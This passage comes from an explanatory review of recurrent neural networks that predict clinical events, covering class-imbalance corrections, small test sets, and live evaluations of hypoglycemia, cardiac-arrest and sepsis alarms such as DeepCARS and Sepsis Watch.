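A prediction of 50% therefore means only average risk, and even 90% means the patient will probably not have the event. For class weights, the equivalent correction is to divide the model's odds by the weight. *Comparison of Bayesian approaches for developing prediction models in rare disease* traces this kind of correction to a 1982 method. The correction assumes that a given set of patient characteristics is equally strong evidence for the disease in the training data and in the real population.

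The formula fits real results well. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant. About 19% of the tumours in their training data were. The formula implies that balancing these data should make the predicted log-odds too high by about 1.44, which would give a calibration intercept of about −1.44. The measured intercepts were between −1.32 and −1.50, compared with about 0.06 without balancing.

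Balancing did not improve the ranking of patients either, and the AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every method. It raised the sensitivity at a threshold of 50% from about 30% to around 70%, but van den Goorbergh and colleagues achieved much the same by keeping the original data and lowering the threshold to 19%.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, found the same pattern in ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. Oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.002 to 0.01, and all three worsened the Brier score. For deaths in intensive care within 48 hours, undersampling raised the Brier score from 0.034 to 0.155. The AUROC clearly improved in only one case, low blood sugar in the eICU data, where undersampling raised it from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered the AUPRC from 0.22 to 0.19.

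*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), which tested models built from decision trees, reports that the correction formula works for undersampling but not for SMOTE, because SMOTE's invented patients also change what patients with the event look like. Recalibrating against real outcomes works more generally, and in that study it reduced the ECE by up to 66%. But *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, cites 2025 simulations in which recalibration could not always undo the damage.

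Most of this evidence comes from regressions and decision trees, not recurrent networks. Balanced batches may still help a network learn from a very rare event. A cautious approach is to train the network with and without them, compare the two versions' AUPRCs on a patient sample with the real event rate, and correct the probabilities of the version with the higher AUPRC.

### More data, pretraining and shared learning

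The most dependable remedy is to train on more examples of the event. In *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* (2025), Zheng, Khan and colleagues trained a new transformer on the records of American veterans, with about five times as many cancer cases as the earlier veterans' model had. Both studies excluded data from the three months before diagnosis. With diagnosis codes alone, the new model's AUROC for cancer within three years was 0.789, compared with 0.76 in the earlier study. Adding the patients' drugs raised it to 0.822. The comparison between the two studies is rough because they used different test patients and defined the cancer slightly differently, but the gain from adding drugs was measured on the same patients.

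Few hospitals can collect five times as many cases, so researchers also try to learn more from the records they have. Pretraining lets a network learn about codes from all patients before it learns to predict the rare outcome. The GRAM results above used rows pretrained on which codes and categories occur together. Without pretraining, GRAM found 10.2% of the second-rarest diagnoses in MIMIC-III instead of 17.9%. Pretraining the ordinary GRU's rows, without the hierarchy, raised its result only from 7.3% to 8.4%. Pretraining on codes alone can't help much with a rare code because the code is just as rare in the pretraining data. Much larger pretrained models don't clearly solve the problem either, since XGBoost roughly matched a version of Epic's CoMET on uncommon diseases.

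Multi-task learning trains one network to predict several outcomes from the same hidden state, in the hope that learning about common outcomes will help it predict rare ones. This seems most promising when the outcomes have similar causes. It is not enough by itself, because the ordinary GRU in the GRAM test predicted 283 groups of diagnoses from one hidden state and still found only 4.5% of the rarest fifth. Common diagnoses also account for most of the training error, so the hidden state mainly comes to represent what helps predict them.

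The network by Zheng and colleagues similarly predicts cancer within five periods, ranging in length from three months to five years. The main results don't include a version trained on a single period, so it is unclear whether predicting all five together helped.

### How few events a test contains

A test on tens of thousands of patients can still be small if few of them have the event. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for a network with a true sensitivity of 80% and an AUROC of 0.85, assuming that patients without the event are plentiful:

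| Events in the test set | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58% to 92% | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| 200 | 74% to 85% | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| 1,300 | 78% to 82% | 0.84 to 0.86 |

With 50 events, a test can't reliably distinguish a mediocre network from an excellent one. Even with 200, it can easily miss a difference of 0.02 between two designs, which is as large as many of the gains researchers report for new networks. At an event rate of 0.5%, collecting 200 events takes 40,000 patients. The cardiac-arrest study's test set covered a full year at a large emergency department, and its 45,819 visits included 202 arrests. The ovarian tumour study's test set had 140 malignant tumours.

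The numbers are even smaller for the highest-risk patients, who matter most for screening. The veterans' test set in the study by Placido and colleagues had about 195,000 patients and 340 cancers, so the highest-risk 0.1% was only about 195 people.

Estimates for subgroups can also rest on very few cases. Zheng and colleagues tested their model on 987,693 veterans, of whom 1,300 had pancreatic cancer. Only 45 of the veterans with cancer were women, 10 were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander and four as Native American. For cancer within a year, they report an AUROC of 0.900 for women (95% interval 0.883 to 0.913). That interval looks too narrow, since 45 cancers would normally give one of about 0.84 to 0.96. This is possibly because the evaluation used four overlapping histories from each patient. Treating these as four separate patients makes the test seem larger than it is, so the interval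 should be calculated by resampling whole patients.

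## What has happened when they ran on live patients?

Almost every result so far comes from old records, where the predictions could not affect anyone's care. Whether patients do better when staff see the predictions is a separate question. Researchers have four main ways to study a finished network, each giving stronger evidence than the one before:

| Study | What researchers do | What it can show |
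|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Run the network on past records | Whether it would have predicted the events |
| Silent run | Run it on live patients without showing staff the output | Whether it still works on data as they arrive |
| Before-and-after comparison | Compare outcomes before and after staff start using it | Whether outcomes changed, but not why |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide who gets care guided by it, or when | Whether it caused the change |

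Testing on past records can make a network look more accurate than it is. If a nurse draws blood at 1 p.m. and the result arrives at 3 p.m., a database that lists the result under 1 p.m. gives the network the information two hours early. A silent run removes this advantage. Nobody responds to the network's alarms during a silent run, so it also avoids cases where staff respond to an alarm and prevent the event it predicted.

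In a before-and-after comparison, the network can get credit for the effects of other changes that happened at the same time, such as new staff or a milder flu season. Randomisation deals with this, but randomising individual patients works poorly on a ward, where the same nurses look after both groups. Researchers therefore often randomise whole hospitals. In a stepped-wedge trial, all the hospitals start without the network and switch to it one after another, in random order.

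### Low blood sugar at Cedars-Sinai

Momenzadeh and colleagues at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, built an LSTM that predicts whether an inpatient will have low blood sugar in the next 24 hours. They describe it in *Development and prospective evaluation of a real-time deep learning model for inpatient hypoglycemia prediction* (June 2026). The data covered 143,124 adult admissions at three hospitals. The network reads the patient's data from the last five days in four-hour steps, including drugs, laboratory results, diet orders and how much of each meal the patient ate.

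According to HealthDay (2026), the LSTM beat all baseline models, with a PPV of 23%, a sensitivity of 44% and an AUPRC of 0.23. For every 100 episodes of low blood sugar, it would catch 44 and raise about 147 false alarms. Its performance stayed stable when the researchers ran it daily on live data, which suggests it does not depend on records that staff complete later.

The alarm threshold was 0.7, but far fewer than 70% of alarms were correct. The network's outputs therefore greatly overstate the risk and need recalibration before a doctor can read them as percentages.

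The researchers estimate that the network could help prevent three to four cases a day at a large hospital. At a PPV of 23%, that would take 13 to 17 alarms a day even if staff prevented every episode the network caught. The test only measured predictions, so it is unknown how many episodes staff would prevent. The prospects for prevention seem fairly good, since staff can reduce insulin or make sure the patient eats. But reducing insulin after a false alarm could leave a patient's blood sugar too high.

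The US National Institutes of Health helped fund the work. Cedars-Sinai has applied for patents on the model, and three of the authors are named as inventors.

### A cardiac-arrest alarm in Korea

The Korean company VUNO sells DeepCARS, which estimates the risk that a patient on a general ward will have a cardiac arrest within 24 hours. Its inputs are blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, age and the time of each measurement. It grew out of DEWS, an LSTM that Kwon and colleagues described in 2018. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Resuscitation* (2023) describes a retrospective test at several hospitals in which DEWS predicted arrests better than the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), with fewer false alarms. MEWS and the similar National Early Warning Score (NEWS) add up points for abnormal vital signs.

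*Prospective, multicenter validation of the deep learning-based cardiac arrest risk management system* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared DeepCARS with older scores and with simple triggers, which raise an alarm when any single measurement is abnormal. All of them ran side by side for three months in four Korean teaching hospitals. The 55,083 admissions included 50 cardiac arrests and 355 unplanned transfers to intensive care.

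| Method | AUROC, arrest or transfer | Alarms that led to an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCARS | 0.869 | 21.6% |
| MEWS | 0.756 | 15.8% |
| NEWS | 0.767 | 10.3% |
| Simple triggers | not given | 1.7% |

At the same sensitivity, DeepCARS raised about half as many alarms as MEWS and less than a third as many as NEWS, but almost four in five of its alarms still led to no intervention.

The hospitals' rapid response teams saw the alarms from every method and decided what to do, so the study was not a silent run. Most of the events were transfers to intensive care, which staff decide on. If a team transferred a patient because of an alarm, the transfer counted as a correct prediction. The comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the absolute figures, since the teams saw all the alarms. The first author works for VUNO.

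The DeepCARS score runs from 0 to 100 but isn't a percentage risk. At Inha University Hospital in 2023, the score reached the alarm threshold of 95 in 2,906 admissions, and in 46 of them (1.6%) the patient had a cardiac arrest on the ward. That was still about 22 times the rate among the other admissions, and the alarm flagged 46 of the 70 patients who had an arrest.

Korea approved DeepCARS as a medical device in 2021, before any study of its effect on patients. European and British certification followed in May 2025, while the American review was still open (Gullapalli, 2025, *VUNO's cardiac arrest risk monitoring system gains EU and UK certification*). Some of the DeepCARS papers mention "partial U.S. regulatory approval". This may refer to the breakthrough designation DeepCARS received in 2023, which can speed up a review but is not an approval.

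### Do patients do better?

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported the Inha figures in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*. Among patients with an alarm, they compared those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with those for whom staff did nothing further. In the first group, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest and 1.70% died, compared with 2.07% and 2.74% in the second.

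This comparison can't show that responding to the alarm helped. Suppose an alarm sounds at noon and the patient has an arrest at 1 p.m., before anyone responds. That patient would probably count in the group without a response, so responding would look protective even if it did nothing. The analysis of survival over time has the same problem, because it measures time from the response for one group and from the alarm for the other. Many patients in the group without a response had also been admitted when the response team was off duty and fewer staff were available. VUNO employees co-wrote the study.

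At Pusan National University Hospital, the same kind of comparison gave the opposite result. Jang, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients*, studied 830 patients whose score reached 91. Doctors intervened for 59% and only observed the rest. Of the patients who received an intervention, 38.2% died, compared with 1.8% of those observed (the abstract gives 34.8% and 9.7%). The doctors had chosen the sickest patients for intervention, and the "interventions" included decisions to forgo life support. Neither hospital's figures measure the effect of the alarm, just as a drug can look deadly when doctors give it mainly to severe cases. All of the Pusan authors work at the hospital or its university, not at VUNO.

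*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) compared 70,933 admissions before DeepCARS was introduced with 93,828 afterwards, which avoids sorting patients by how staff responded. The three Korean hospitals had no rapid response team and introduced the system at different times. After adjustment for age, illness and other factors, cardiac arrests were 21% lower (95% interval 4% to 35%) and deaths were 15% lower.

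The fall in deaths looks too large for the alarms to explain. There were about 170 fewer deaths than expected, but only 1,240 of the later admissions triggered an alarm. To account for the whole fall, the alarms would have had to prevent the deaths of about one in seven flagged patients, although nobody was required to respond. Staff could also see scores below the alarm threshold, which may have helped some patients. But the time from alarm to treatment was not clearly shorter than before.

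Arrests that ended in death or severe disability were about as common after the change as before, at 91 and 89 per 100,000 admissions, but arrests with a good recovery fell from 55 to 25. Kim and colleagues suggest that the system prevented the more reversible arrests, which would be a benefit, but the difference could also be chance. A national healthcare crisis in 2024 overlapped with almost the whole later period at one hospital. When the researchers compared only matched patients from the same hospital and year, the reduction in deaths remained, but the reduction in arrests was no longer statistically clear. Four of the nine authors work for VUNO.

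### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina put a recurrent network into routine use earlier than most hospitals. The system, Sepsis Watch, predicts whether an emergency patient will develop sepsis within four hours. A statistical model first fills in each measurement as a continuous curve, and an RNN then updates the risk every hour, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020). The developers also built one web page to check the data connections and another to track average inputs and outputs. Staff view the patients in a web application, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020).

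In the retrospective test, *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (2020), the network beat clinical scores and earlier machine-learning methods. Duke's own innovation institute and American government agencies partly funded that test. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025) reports that the system, Sepsis Watch, was available 99.3% of the time in a six-month pilot. The review also credits the system with better treatment, but the figures the review quotes, such as 62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, describe care before the system started. The pilot shows that a hospital can run such a network reliably, but it doesn't show that fewer patients died.

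### Randomised trials

No randomised trial of a recurrent network seems to have reported its effect on patients yet, but one has finished recruiting. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes VITAL-MD, a stepped-wedge trial of DeepCARS at four Korean hospitals. The trial ran from April 2025 to March 2026, and the researchers expect the main results in 2027. VUNO employees are among the authors.

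The trial compares DeepCARS with the hospitals' usual warning scores. It doesn't add staff or require a response to alarms. Each hospital chose an alarm threshold that would produce about as many alarms as its existing system. The main outcome is cardiac arrest among patients who reach that threshold.

VITAL-MD may still miss a real benefit. Its planned size assumes that 6.7% of these patients would have an arrest under usual care and that DeepCARS would reduce this by 40%. At Inha, one of the four hospitals, the rate in 2023 was only 1.6%. If the rate in the trial is similarly low, there will be far fewer arrests to compare than planned. The protocol also required hospitals to be new to DeepCARS, but Inha took part in both the 2021–2022 validation and the 2023 study. If its staff had already learned from the system, the measured difference could shrink.

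*Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (November 2026) reports a "confirmatory trial" of DeepiCARS, an approved intensive-care system that combines a recurrent network with boosted trees. The trial was a retrospective test on 214 patients and assigned no treatment, so it did not test the system's effect on patients.

Randomised trials of alert systems not built on RNNs have had mixed results. A risk display called CoMET (unrelated to Epic's model) did not improve outcomes, but CONCERN, which uses nurses' records, reduced deaths.

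### Why an accurate alarm may change nothing

Suppose that 100 patients are going to have a cardiac arrest and a network raises an alarm for 70 of them. Staff are already treating 30 of these as emergencies, and for another 15 the alarm comes too late. If staff act on 15 of the remaining 25 alarms and treatment works for a third of those patients, the network prevents five arrests, a reduction of only 5% despite its sensitivity of 70%.

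Staff often already know that a patient is in danger because they supply the data. DeepCARS updates its score when someone records new vital signs, so a nurse has usually just seen the patient. It also uses the times of the measurements, which Cho and colleagues say reflect how closely staff are monitoring the patient.

The same dependence can delay an alarm. Nurses on general wards typically measure vital signs three or four times a day, so a patient can get worse for hours before the network receives new data. In the four-hospital study, DeepCARS had identified 38.7% of the patients 15 hours before they deteriorated, which was more than the 25.2% for MEWS but still fewer than half.

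Sometimes no treatment would change the outcome. In the external test of DeepiCARS, 2,129 of the 2,782 events were deaths without an attempt at resuscitation, many of them probably expected. The AUROC was 0.96 for all events but 0.87 for arrests in which staff attempted resuscitation, the group in which a warning is more likely to matter. Even when treatment exists, the response may not be effective. Kim and colleagues cite a Cochrane review which concluded that conventional warning scores and rapid response systems may make little or no difference to arrests or deaths.

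Frequent false alarms can also prevent a response, because they leave staff with less time to check the next alarm and less reason to trust it. Timing matters too. Inha's response team worked from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, about a third of the week, and about half of the admissions with an alarm had no further reassessment or treatment within 24 hours.
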